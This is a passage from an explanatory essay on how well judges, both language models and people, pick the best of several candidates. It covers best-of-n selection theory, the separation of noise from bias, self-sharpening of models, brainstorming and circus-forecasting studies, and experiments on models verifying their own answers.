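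Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of all pairs. When it compared two answers directly, ties became rare, and the share of the gain it captured in a best-of-two test rose from 21% to 61%. The 61% is probably an overestimate, because some of the pairs in that test were very easy. Five other judges scored a smaller sample of prompts, and the share each captured was within about six percentage points of the formula's prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had a correlation of 0.70 and captured 69%, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. The formula therefore gives a good first estimate for small numbers of candidates, as long as the correlation is measured within prompts.

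### What happens at the extremes

The formula assumes that the generator draws each candidate independently, that quality has no upper limit, and that the score is as good a guide to quality among the very best candidates as among ordinary ones. The last assumption matters more as n grows, because the winner comes from a smaller and smaller top share of the generator's scores. With 64 candidates, the winner is in the top 1% about half the time. Testing the judge on typical answers reveals little about its accuracy among such high-scoring candidates.

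A very high score can mean that the candidate is excellent, or that the judge made a large error in its favour. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that the relative likelihood of these explanations depends on how common large errors are. They assume that quality has an upper limit and that the score is quality plus an independent error:

- If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score almost always needs high quality as well. Adding candidates keeps helping, and the expected quality of the winner approaches the limit.
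- If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which makes large errors more common, the gain levels off below the limit.
- If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones occur now and then, an extreme score is almost always the result of one of them. With enough candidates, the winner is on average no better than a random pick.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a result similar to the bell-curve case when quality has no upper limit. If the judge's large errors are rare enough, the expected quality of the chosen candidates grows without limit as the minimum score is raised.

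Even when a judge's errors follow a bell curve, best-of-n selection can do worse than choosing at random if the errors are larger for bad candidates. For example, if an examiner marks clear essays accurately but guesses wildly when an essay makes no sense, then with enough essays the highest mark will probably go to one that makes no sense. Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this, since one judge in the simulations by Gui and colleagues failed in this way with a rank accuracy of 83%.

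Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on public collections of answers and found few such failures, all in code generation. But those collections had only 32 answers per prompt, so a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores would hardly have affected the results. A developer who plans to choose among thousands of candidates would have to check whether the judge's highest scores are reliable at that scale.

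A pass/fail judge reaches its limit much sooner. Its highest score is "pass", and in the first example only 64% of the answers that pass are correct. Iyengar proves the general version for judges with a fixed set of possible scores: as the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest score the judge ever gives.

### Noise and bias

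A correlation of 0.3 can have two different causes. The judge may be *noisy*, with scores that vary randomly around the true quality, as when a reader marks the same poem differently on different days. Or it may be *biased*, consistently measuring something only loosely related to quality, such as length or confident tone. One round of best-of-n selection gives the same expected gain in both cases, but repeating the judgment helps only with noise.

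Suppose that the judge is purely noisy and that its errors are independent each time. The average of k scores then has a correlation with quality of

√(kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)).

With ρ = 0.3, the average of twenty scores has a correlation of about 0.82 with true quality. Scoring ten candidates twenty times each gives an expected gain of about 1.25 standard deviations. Using the same 200 judgements to score 200 candidates once each gives only 0.82 standard deviations. If scoring takes little compute and the errors are independent, it is better to score a few candidates repeatedly than many candidates once.

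If a judge's errors are all bias, it gives the same score every time, so averaging twenty scores leaves the correlation with quality at 0.3. Most judges have both bias and noise. Averaging removes the noise, leaving the correlation between the judge's long-run average score and quality.

The pass/fail example works the same way. Keeping only answers that also pass a second check raises the share of correct answers from 64% to 83% if the two checks make independent errors, but leaves it at 64% if they make the same errors.

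Iyengar found both patterns among eight language models acting as judges. Each call went to one of the eight at random, and an answer passed if most of nine calls accepted it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls instead of one made wrong answers pass 25% less often and correct answers 7% more often. The success rate with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The majority vote raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the success rate hardly changed. A second judge can therefore accept the same wrong answers as the first, even if it is a different model.

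Scoring the same answer repeatedly reveals noise, because a noisy judge's scores vary. Detecting bias requires an outside check, such as a set of answers that someone has already marked. Such a set can make even a judge that favours worse answers useful, because a developer could use it to reverse the weights, as Song and colleagues point out.

Giving the judge more time to think may not help either. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves that thinking cannot make a judge more accurate than the best possible use of the information it has. In the paper's experiments, judges predicted which of two machine-learning programs would perform better, without running either. Letting the model Qwen3.5-9B reason first raised its accuracy only from 52.8% to 53.1%. ForeCritic, a judge that the researchers trained on the results of real runs, reached 79.4%.

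This result doesn't quite fit the pattern the theorem predicts, though the paper treats it as if it does. ForeCritic reaches about 79% accuracy, also without running the programs, so the text of the two programs and their task must contain enough information for that accuracy. The reasoning judge was far below any ceiling the theorem sets. It seems to have lacked knowledge of how such programs usually turn out, which came from training on real results rather than from thinking.

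### Sharpening: when the model is its own judge

Some methods train a model on its own answers with no answer key, no tests and no other judge. Their success is puzzling because a model can't create information about the world by processing its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain it as *sharpening*, in which a model may already contain knowledge that its ordinary answers seldom show, and training on selected answers makes that knowledge easier to reach.

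The main example of a built-in judge is the probability that the model assigns to a complete answer. *Greedy decoding*, which chooses the most likely next piece of text at each step, doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer. Suppose the model begins 60% of its answers one way and 40% another. The first beginning leads to ten equally likely endings, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 6%. The second leads to the same ending 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding picks the first beginning, so it produces an answer with a probability of only 6%.

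A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most likely of all possible answers can be extremely hard. Judging by this standard is therefore easier for the model than generating. To sharpen the model, developers sample several answers to each question, keep the one with the highest probability and train the model on the results. In the example, the 36% answer appears at least once in ten samples about 99% of the time, so a model that learned perfectly from these picks would give that answer about 99% of the time instead of 36%.

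Sharpening is an improvement only if the most likely answer is a good one. If the 36% answer is wrong, sharpening turns an occasional mistake into an almost certain one. The model's probabilities act as a judge with no noise, so all of that judge's errors are bias.

In practice these probabilities often carry some useful information. When Huang and colleagues tested several small models on mathematics, science and logic questions, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Picking the likeliest of 50 answers always beat ordinary sampling, but it beat greedy decoding only for some combinations of model and task. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 answers. More samples sometimes made the results worse, partly because short answers tend to have higher probabilities. The method therefore chose answers that skipped the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

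Training on the selected answers preserved part of the gain. The accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, one of the small models, rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition mathematics but by only 2% on grade-school mathematics. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose combinations that had already shown promise and reported the best result during training.

Majority voting is another form of sharpening, in which the model gives many answers and keeps the most common one. In Iyengar's figures, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average competition problem on 27% of its attempts. Majority voting raises this to about 43%, and further samples don't improve it. With enough samples, though, the model gets 98% of the problems right at least once, so for more than half of the problems, the correct answer is among the samples but isn't the most common one. A judge with information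 from outside the model could find many of these answers.

Sharpening also can't work on answers the model almost never produces. Huang and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*, the average over questions of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives its likeliest answer. For a single question, 1/p is the average number of samples needed to see that answer once. A few difficult questions can dominate the average. If p is 0.5 for half the questions and 0.001 for the other half, the coefficient is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Filtering and then training comes close to that minimum, so better filtering wouldn't remove the need for coverage.

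The limit is similar for an external judge. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that the generator's coverage and the judge's errors together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible method. An average success rate is a poor guide to coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on competition problems, and in ten attempts it solves 61% of them at least once. If its chance were 27% on every problem, it would solve 96%, but it almost never solves about a third of them.

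Huang and colleagues show that, in theory, reinforcement learning can avoid the need for coverage by deliberately exploring unusual answers. This works if the model's structure is simple enough that the probabilities of some answers indicate which others are worth trying. They prove this for a highly simplified kind of model. Even there, the method only finds the answer to which the original model assigns the highest probability, and it cannot determine whether that answer is right.

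## How well do people recognise the best of their own ideas?

The formulas in the previous section depend on how closely the poet's opinion of each line follows its true quality, which the poet doesn't know. Psychologists have tried to measure something similar by asking people to produce ideas and then pick the best ones. In many of these experiments, people chose no better than chance. It is less clear whether they judged badly or were looking for something other than what the experimenters measured.

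### Choosing after a brainstorm

The experiments grew out of research on brainstorming, a method that the advertising agent Alex Osborn set out in a 1953 book. People list as many ideas as they can and postpone all criticism. Osborn reasoned that a longer list is more likely to include an excellent idea. If one idea in fifty is excellent, a list of twenty has about a 33% chance of including at least one, and a list of a hundred has about an 87% chance. He also expected people with more good ideas to choose better ones, but researchers seldom checked this.

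Rietzschel (2005) tested this in his doctoral dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality*, and later published the experiments with his supervisors, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe. In the first experiment, 138 students in groups of three suggested ways to improve teaching in their own psychology department. Some groups worked together. In others, the three members worked alone and Rietzschel pooled their lists afterwards. Each group that worked together then chose its four best ideas, and each student who worked alone chose the best four from their own list.

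A trained rater, who didn't know which kind of group an idea came from, scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility. A second rater checked a tenth of the scores and largely agreed. Using hypnosis to improve students' concentration counted as highly original, and teaching in smaller groups as highly unoriginal.

When students worked alone, they produced about 57 ideas per group, compared with 27 when they worked together. They also had more good ideas, about 13 per group compared with 4, counting an idea as good if it scored above average on both scales. Yet the two kinds of group chose ideas of about the same quality, and overall their choices were no better than their average idea. The number of good ideas a group had was also almost uncorrelated with the originality of the ones it chose (a correlation of 0.02).

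We would expect this if the students' preferences were unrelated to the rater's scores, because a longer list doesn't help someone who picks at random.

The experiment was an imperfect test because the average originality score was only about 1.5, close to the bottom of the scale, so an idea that scored 2 could count as good. The students who worked alone also never saw the pooled list, so they could not choose from all 57 ideas. In an earlier experiment by Putman and Paulus, which Rietzschel describes, people who had worked alone chose from their pooled ideas. They chose more original ideas than groups that had worked together throughout. Even so, the five ideas a group chose were only 60–70% as original as its five most original ideas.

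The students in Rietzschel's study were generally satisfied with the ideas they chose. Those who had worked together rated their satisfaction at 7.4 out of 9, compared with 6.6 for those who had worked alone. But their satisfaction did not indicate that they had chosen the ideas the rater preferred.

### What people mean by "best"

Video recordings showed that many of the groups' discussions were about specific complaints about courses and teachers, so the students may have been choosing the changes they most wanted. A student in a crowded lecture hall, for example, has good reason to prefer smaller classes to hypnosis.

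Rietzschel gave 85 students a list of 50 ideas from earlier sessions. He asked half of them to choose the four best ideas and the other half to choose the four most creative. The students also rated all 50 ideas, either before or after choosing. Their average ratings agreed closely with those of the trained raters, at 0.87 for originality and 0.82 for feasibility on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are weaker evidence about any one student, because averaging 85 sets of ratings removes most of the individual noise.

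Students who chose the "best" ideas picked ones that were *less* original than the average on the list. Confused judges would pick ideas of about average originality, so picks reliably below average point to a preference. The students' own reports fit this, since the more they tried to pick the best ideas, the more they said they looked for feasible and desirable ones, and the less for original ones. Students who chose the "most creative" ideas picked clearly more original ones but were less happy with the result.

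In another experiment, 102 students chose one idea from their own lists. Rietzschel told half of them to generate and choose original ideas, and the other half to rely on their experience as students. In a third experiment, 55 students were told to choose either "the best" of their own ideas or one that was both original and feasible. The table compares the originality of the chosen ideas with the average originality of the ideas available. The figures for the 55 students combine several versions of the task.

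| Task | Instruction | Average available | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from a list of 50 | Best | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| Four from a list of 50 | Most creative | 2.18 | 2.78 |
| One of their own (102 students) | Draw on experience | 2.19 | 2.12 |
| One of their own (102 students) | Original | 2.31 | 2.64 |
| One of their own (55 students) | Best | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| One of their own (55 students) | Original and feasible | 2.14 | 2.46 |

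Telling participants to choose original ideas did not make the chosen ideas less feasible. In the list experiment, telling students to choose creative ideas reduced feasibility only among those who had rated the ideas first. Rietzschel suggests that rating the ideas made these students more aware of a conflict between originality and feasibility, so they gave up feasibility to get originality.

The experiment with 102 students also varied the topic. Half of the students suggested improvements to lectures only, and this narrower topic led to more original ideas but not to more original choices. *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2014) reports the same pattern. A narrow topic and creativity instructions both improved the ideas people had, but only the instructions improved the ones they chose. With a narrow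 topic alone, people still chose ideas for qualities other than originality.

Rietzschel concluded that people cannot easily choose for originality and feasibility at once, because they see the two as contradictory. Li and Baas, in *Group idea generation and selection*, also describe groups as poor at choosing ideas with both qualities. The last row of the table gives some reason to doubt this. Students who had to consider both qualities improved on their average by 0.32 points, and students who had to consider only originality improved on theirs by 0.33. Only the second gain was statistically significant, but it came from about twice as many students. An even smaller experiment, in which 30 students chose from other people's lists, found no benefit from naming both criteria. The evidence is too limited to show that people can't choose for both.

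Looking at the ideas more carefully didn't help much either. Some of the 55 students first crossed out every idea that wasn't good enough, while others marked the ones that were. Those who crossed ideas out had ten left to consider, compared with six for the others, but their final choices were no better. In the list experiment, rating all 50 ideas beforehand didn't lead to more original choices.

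The wrong criterion explains why students who wanted the "best" idea gained nothing in originality, but even students given the right instruction judged with only modest skill. If the ideas on one person's list vary about as much as the chosen ideas did, the gain of 0.33 points is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Under the best-of-n formula, a weak judge with a correlation of 0.3 would gain slightly more than that from ten candidates.

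### Other people's ideas and intuitive choices

People might choose badly because they are attached to their own ideas. Zhu, Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2020), in *Creativity*, tested this by asking people for six creative solutions to a social problem. Each person then picked the one they thought most creative, and somebody else picked from the same list. Both picked equally creative ideas, which were no better than the list's average. If quality followed a bell curve, a perfect judge would pick ideas almost 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on average, so there was probably room to do better.

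It is harder to explain this result by saying that people used a different criterion, because their task was to choose the most *creative* idea. They may still have given too much weight to practicality. The six ideas may also have been similar in quality, since everyone had been trying to be creative from the start, and small differences are hard to detect. But attachment to one's own ideas can't be the main problem here, because a stranger did no better.

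An earlier pair of experiments by Zhu and other colleagues found one condition in which people clearly beat chance. Participants chose the six most creative of 18 ideas for encouraging people to take the train (described in Wronska, 2020, *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here’s a way to overcome this*). The instructions explained that a creative idea had to be both original and useful. Creativity experts had scored the ideas in advance. Half the participants chose intuitively, and the other half analysed the ideas carefully.

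The intuitive group chose faster, and its choices were more creative and more original than the average idea. The careful group's choices were no more creative than average. Both groups chose ideas that were more useful than average, so the careful group had found useful ideas but missed original ones, much like the students who looked for the "best" way to improve teaching. The result was the same in the second experiment, which reversed the order of choosing and rating.

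Wronska argues that analysis draws attention to what might go wrong. An original idea raises more doubts about whether it will work and what other people will think, so it looks worse the longer someone considers it. But she notes that the experiments had no control group that chose without special instructions. Intuition may have helped, or the instruction to deliberate may have made people choose worse than they normally would. Participants also chose six ideas from a ready-made list, where they could compare every option at a glance, so the result may not apply to a poet who has spent a week on each of three drafts.

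### Predicting what an audience will like

All these experiments defined a good choice as one that expert or trained raters would score highly. None tested whether an idea, such as introducing hypnosis in the psychology department, worked in practice. *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) used a more direct outside check by asking circus professionals to predict how the public would react to new acts.

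The 339 circus professionals came from 43 countries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 were creators, who develop and perform acts, 120 were managers, who decide which acts go into a show, and 42 did both. Another 150 participants had no connection with the circus. Each person watched ten videos, chosen at random from 100, and predicted what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video or go to see the show. Creators who had submitted videos also made predictions about their own.

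The answers came from a separate audience of 13,248 people, who each watched one randomly chosen video, rated it on a seven-point scale and had the chance to share it. To measure financial support, each person also received a small cash bonus and could give any part of it to the performers.

Creators predicted the reactions to other people's acts more accurately than managers did. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that managers were no better than laypeople, and on one measure were worse. People who did both jobs fell between creators and managers. Some of the most successful acts were highly unconventional, and managers tended to undervalue these, according to Lee (2016) in an article for Stanford's business school. The difference between creators and managers was largest for these acts, which matter most to a show looking for something new.

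Most of the managers had once been creators, so they didn't lack experience of making acts. Berg attributes the difference to what the two jobs require. Creators regularly look for new combinations that might work, whereas managers start from finished acts and compare them with past successes. But people who become managers may differ from those who remain creators, so the comparison can't show that the job caused the difference.

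In a laboratory experiment, Berg randomly assigned people to be "creators", who spent time inventing products, or "managers", who listed criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked the same four product ideas, which consumers had already judged. The creators were more likely than the managers to put the consumers' favourite first. However, that favourite was also highly novel, so anything that made people more favourable to novelty would have improved their ranking. The experiment shows that a short spell of inventing can correct a bias against novel ideas, but not that it makes people better judges when the best idea is conventional.

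The creators lost their advantage when they predicted the reaction to their own acts, because they overestimated how much the audience would like those acts. But a juggler who overrates each of five acts by the same amount will still put the best one in the show. The error matters when the juggler decides whether any of the five is good enough, or whether to give the slot to someone else's act. The circus study is therefore a good reason to let creators judge each other's work, but it provides little evidence about whether they can rank their own.

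Success can also mislead creators. INSEAD Knowledge reports that those with a strong record of success were especially poor judges, probably because of overconfidence. In Berg's own, narrower summary, creators lost their advantage over managers when they had poor ideas that succeeded anyway. On that account, the problem is misleading feedback, as when a performer whose weak act draws a full audience for unrelated reasons learns to trust the poor judgement behind it.

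### Judging an idea before it is finished

Most creative decisions come long before the work is finished, when a person chooses which rough idea to spend time on. *When silver is gold* (Berg, 2019) reports five experiments that tested how well people make that choice. Participants typically thought of three rough solutions to a design problem, such as how to stop people from falling asleep in self-driving cars. They ranked the three by how creative each could become, then developed one. Experts and consumers rated the finished ideas.

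Walsh (2019) explains that the results depended on how much time people had to develop their ideas. The idea they had ranked first was usually the most creative when they spent only a little time on development, but the one they had ranked second tended to do best when they spent longer. If people had been guessing, neither rank would have had an advantage. They seem to have recognised which idea was better at that moment but underestimated how much another could improve.

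Independent raters found that the second-ranked ideas were more abstract. An abstract idea needs development before anyone can see its merits, because it lacks the details that show why a concrete idea might work. Berg found that people were better at identifying their most promising idea if they first asked *why* it was good, which encourages more abstract thinking than asking *how*.

The quality of a rough idea depends partly on what its maker will do with it, so a judge is not choosing from a fixed set of candidates and can be right about the sketch but wrong about the result. If the poet has an afternoon, the favourite line is probably the best choice. If the poet has a month, it would be better to keep two lines and develop both, as Berg advises for people with enough time and resources.

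The rule about second place probably won't hold for long lists. With ten or twenty ideas, Berg expects the most promising one to be somewhere in the top half of a person's ranking, though not first. Keeping only the top-ranked idea would then discard the best one, but dropping the bottom half would usually keep it.

### The equal-odds rule

The experiments last an hour or so and mostly involve students. If experienced creators could reliably recognise their best work, they might be expected to publish fewer failures as their judgement improved. Simonton's *equal-odds rule* holds that this doesn't happen. In the form most relevant here, each work a person produces has the same chance of becoming a success, whether it comes early or late, and in a busy year or a quiet one. If *h* is that person's success rate and *N* the number of works, then

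expected number of successes = h × N.

The Sarnecka Lab (2017) explains in a blog post that Simonton's data best fitted the assumption that a creator's success rate stays the same from one period to another. A composer with a success rate of 10% would expect two successes from a period with 20 works and six from a period with 60. Creators were most likely to produce great works during the periods when they produced the most work of any kind. The Belgian sociologist Adolphe Quetelet noticed a close connection between output and success almost two centuries ago.

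More recent evidence comes from Liu and coauthors, who studied when in their careers scientists published their most cited paper (Matt Clancy, quoted in Young 2023). Every paper had about the same chance of being the most cited, so for a scientist with 50 papers, each had about a 2% chance. Clancy, an economist, found this surprising because the average number of citations per paper falls as scientists get older, which should make the most cited paper less likely to come late. Both findings can be true if later papers vary more, with extra failures lowering the average while the occasional success is as large as before. The equal odds would then apply only to a scientist's greatest success, not to success in general.

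A strong correlation between output and successes is weak evidence for the rule. In the brainstorming research Rietzschel reviews, the number of good ideas correlated with the total at 0.69 in one study and 0.82 in another. But the good ideas are part of the total, so the two numbers will tend to rise together even if the success rate changes somewhat. *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, a study of people inventing uses for objects, describes the rule as a link between higher output and higher creativity. That looser claim could be true even if productive people had a higher success rate.

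*Strict Equal Odds* proposes a sharper test, based on how widely creators' numbers of successes vary around the expected number. Suppose everyone has the same success rate of 10%, and each work succeeds or fails independently. Creators with 100 works should then have ten successes on average, with a standard deviation of three. If the results vary more than this, creators probably differ in their success rates, which the usual version of the rule allows. If they vary much less, with nearly everyone having between nine and eleven successes, that is strong evidence against the rule, because independent chances don't produce such regular results.

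Rietzschel's experiments provide some evidence against equal odds within a single part of a topic. He asked people for ways to improve health, after some of them had answered questions about one part of the topic, such as nutrition. The more ideas people had within one part, the more original those ideas were on average, probably because obvious ideas come to mind first. Someone listing uses for a brick will think of building a shed before using the brick as a percussion instrument. Later ideas can therefore be better than earlier ones if the goal is originality. But they were also less feasible, so the gain in overall quality is uncertain. Across the whole topic, the usual pattern held, and people with more ideas found that their ideas were no more original on average.

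Even if the equal-odds rule were right for published work, it would not show that creators are poor judges, because they have already chosen which works to publish. A novelist who writes ten drafts and publishes the best one may have a much higher success rate than one who publishes all ten, and both rates could stay constant for forty years. A constant rate would suggest only that judgement doesn't improve noticeably with experience, or that something else cancels the improvement, such as more ambitious projects or readers who expect more.

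Simonton claimed that people are poor at recognising their best ideas and don't get better at it during their careers. That may be too pessimistic about some experienced creators. A composer can judge finished pieces, often after hearing them performed or learning how audiences received them, while the students in the brainstorming experiments had to judge one-line suggestions without knowing how any of them would turn out.

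## On which tasks do language models judge better than they generate?

Researchers can test a language model's judgement by sampling a hundred answers to one question, having the model judge them all, and then checking which were right. The results vary with the task, the size of the model and the source of the wrong answers.

### Mathematics and the size of the model

Song and colleagues made the most systematic early measurements of the generation–verification gap. They used open base models from 2023 and 2024, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. In one method, the model labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score was the probability of "Correct". In another, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10.

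On mathematics problems, nearly every method gave the smallest models no gain, even though they solved some of the problems. One exception was the labelling method with a well-chosen threshold, which gave the smallest Qwen-2 model (half a billion parameters) a gap of 3.4 points. Among medium and large models, judging with written reasoning always produced a positive gap, while the labelling method sometimes produced none, even for a model with 32 billion parameters.

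When the models gave scores with written reasoning, the relative gap (the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieved) rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, but the absolute gap did not. For Qwen-2, the absolute gap was 2.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 72 billion, because the larger model had fewer errors left to remove.

Song and colleagues also had one model judge another's answers. With the same generator, larger judges produced larger gaps. With the same judge, the gap shrank as the generator grew, because a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. Having a small model judge a large one did not always help. As a model that judges its own work grows, its judgement improves, but its mistakes also become harder to detect.

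### Trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues expected judging to help little on trivia, since a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't. They tested this with 3,610 factual questions and, for contrast, 288 sudoku puzzles on 4-by-4 grids, each with only one solution. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen-2, using the better of two thresholds for trivia.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
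|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Filtering raised the largest model's sudoku accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The largest Qwen-1.5 and Llama 3.1 models also improved, but most smaller models did not.

This is surprising because sudoku is the standard example of a puzzle that is easy to check. But the theory behind this compares how quickly the work of solving and checking grows with the size of the grid, and it assumes that both are done without error. A particular model may still fail at the check. For a 4-by-4 grid, the judge has to examine four rows, four columns and four boxes, and confirm that the original clues are still there. A short program does this perfectly, but a language model has to do it in text, where the digits of a column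 are not next to each other, and one slip can reverse the verdict.

Even the largest model was far from a perfect check. If its pass rates were the same for every puzzle, the odds rule for pass/fail judges implies that it was only about 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one, and three quarters of the grids it accepted were still wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model accepted correct and wrong grids at about the same rate.

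Song and colleagues suggest that the models' pretraining data included many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku. They formed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. If it is right, exposure to examples of checking a particular kind of work matters more than how easy that work is to check in principle.

### Choosing one answer from several

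Filtering can succeed by removing only the worst answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, set a harder test, in which the model had to pick its single best answer. The model first wrote several answers to a question. The generation score was the mark for one of these, picked at random, and the choice score was the mark for the answer the model picked after seeing them all. Both scores used the same answers and marking, so any difference beyond chance came from the model's choice.

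In 54 of 56 comparisons, covering mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, models choosing between answers did not do significantly better than a random pick. Both exceptions were in trivia, where Llama-2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5-turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. Some models did much worse than chance. Llama-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia, although a judge with no information would have matched the random pick. Unreadable choices may explain part of the fall, because Jiang and colleagues scored these as the worst available answer.

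The count of 54 makes judging look worse than it was. Failing to find a significant improvement doesn't show that there was none, and the strongest models had small positive differences on most tasks. GPT-4-turbo, for example, went from 93.6% to 94.3% on grade-school mathematics, where it could have gained at most 6.4 points. Jiang and colleagues also sampled only answers to which the model assigned a high probability, so there may have been little difference between them.

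They then looked for the cause:

- **Instructions.** Adding more worked examples of choosing had mixed effects. With three times as many, the chat version of Llama-2 70B reduced its deficit on mathematics from 5.9 points to 3.9, but the 13B version's deficit grew from 5.5 to 6.8. Examples with written reasoning made little difference.
- **The training objective.** Most language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, which is closer to generating than to judging. Two models that had learned partly by filling in missing passages gained 4 to 6 points from choosing on trivia and truthfulness. But their training data also differed, so the objective may not be the reason.
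- **The wrong answers.** Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong mathematical answers by 100. The models then chose much better.

The last result is the most informative because it shows that the models could judge answers but had trouble recognizing their own mistakes. A model usually assigns a fairly high probability to the wrong answers it produces. Whatever led it to produce an answer can also make that answer look right when the model judges it.

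### Facts a model recognises but cannot recall

The source of the wrong answers may also explain why Davidson and colleagues found a gap with invented facts and Song and colleagues found almost none with trivia. The researchers supplied the candidate answers in the experiments with invented facts, whereas the model judged its own answers in the trivia test.

Davidson and colleagues also studied GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, both of which now have successors. They couldn't control what these models were trained on, so they compared facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When a fact had very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor recognise it. With more coverage, they could recognise it but often couldn't produce it, and with extensive coverage they could do both.

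Basketball scores from 2013 were in the middle range. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked directly. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it judged a right score and a wrong score separately, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2% of the time, both 10% of the time, and neither 18% of the time.

If the same rates held for the model's own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the model is likely to rate its own wrong scores as more plausible than wrong scores from elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering, but their experiment with weekly music charts shows that the choice of wrong answer matters. Both models were worse at rejecting a song for a given chart position if it had held that position in a neighbouring week.

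Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their smaller models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the earlier facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly. This slow forgetting is a disadvantage when facts change. After training on a new answer, the models produced only that answer but accepted both it and the old one, so filtering could let an outdated answer through.

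Longer reasoning did not meaningfully improve recall or overall recognition accuracy in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

### Learning logic from its own verdicts

Knights and Knaves puzzles are a cleaner test of reasoning. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says Ben is a knave, and Ben says they are both knights. If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. To check a proposed solution, the judge only has to confirm that every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false.

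Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used these puzzles to test how much a model can learn without an answer key. Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers labeled a solution correct or incorrect if at least 60% of the model's verdicts agreed, and discarded it otherwise. They then trained the model to make the solutions labeled correct more likely and those labeled incorrect less likely. For comparison, they trained another copy using the true labels. All the training puzzles had two or three people.

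| People in the puzzle | Accuracy before training | After training on its own verdicts | After training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 62.0% | 70.9% | 78.4% |
| 4–5 | 31.0% | 45.4% | 52.6% |
| 6–8 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 21.4% |

The model improved even on puzzles larger than any in its training. But further training on its own verdicts, including some on puzzles with four or five people, never raised its accuracy on the largest puzzles above about 21%, while the best runs with true labels reached about 30%. Most of the improvement came from more often solving puzzles the model could already solve sometimes. After one round, average accuracy over all the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78%.

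The judge was surprisingly weak for such a gain. Given 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the original model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones. After training, it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect solutions, so learning from its verdicts improved the judge as well as the generator. The one-billion-parameter version accepted 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions before training, which is hardly better than chance. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% at the best threshold.

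The 12-billion-parameter version improved almost as much without true labels as with them. Qi and colleagues had it criticise and revise its solutions, then trained it on cases where it judged that a revision had turned a wrong solution into a right one. Its average accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true labels. The same method raised the 4B model's accuracy from 31.0% to 42.2%, compared with 46.6% with true labels, but left the 1B model at 7.8%. The gains were limited partly because revision also made some correct solutions wrong. In a sample of 100 solutions from the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 and spoiled 12. For the 1B model, harmful changes were almost as common as helpful ones.

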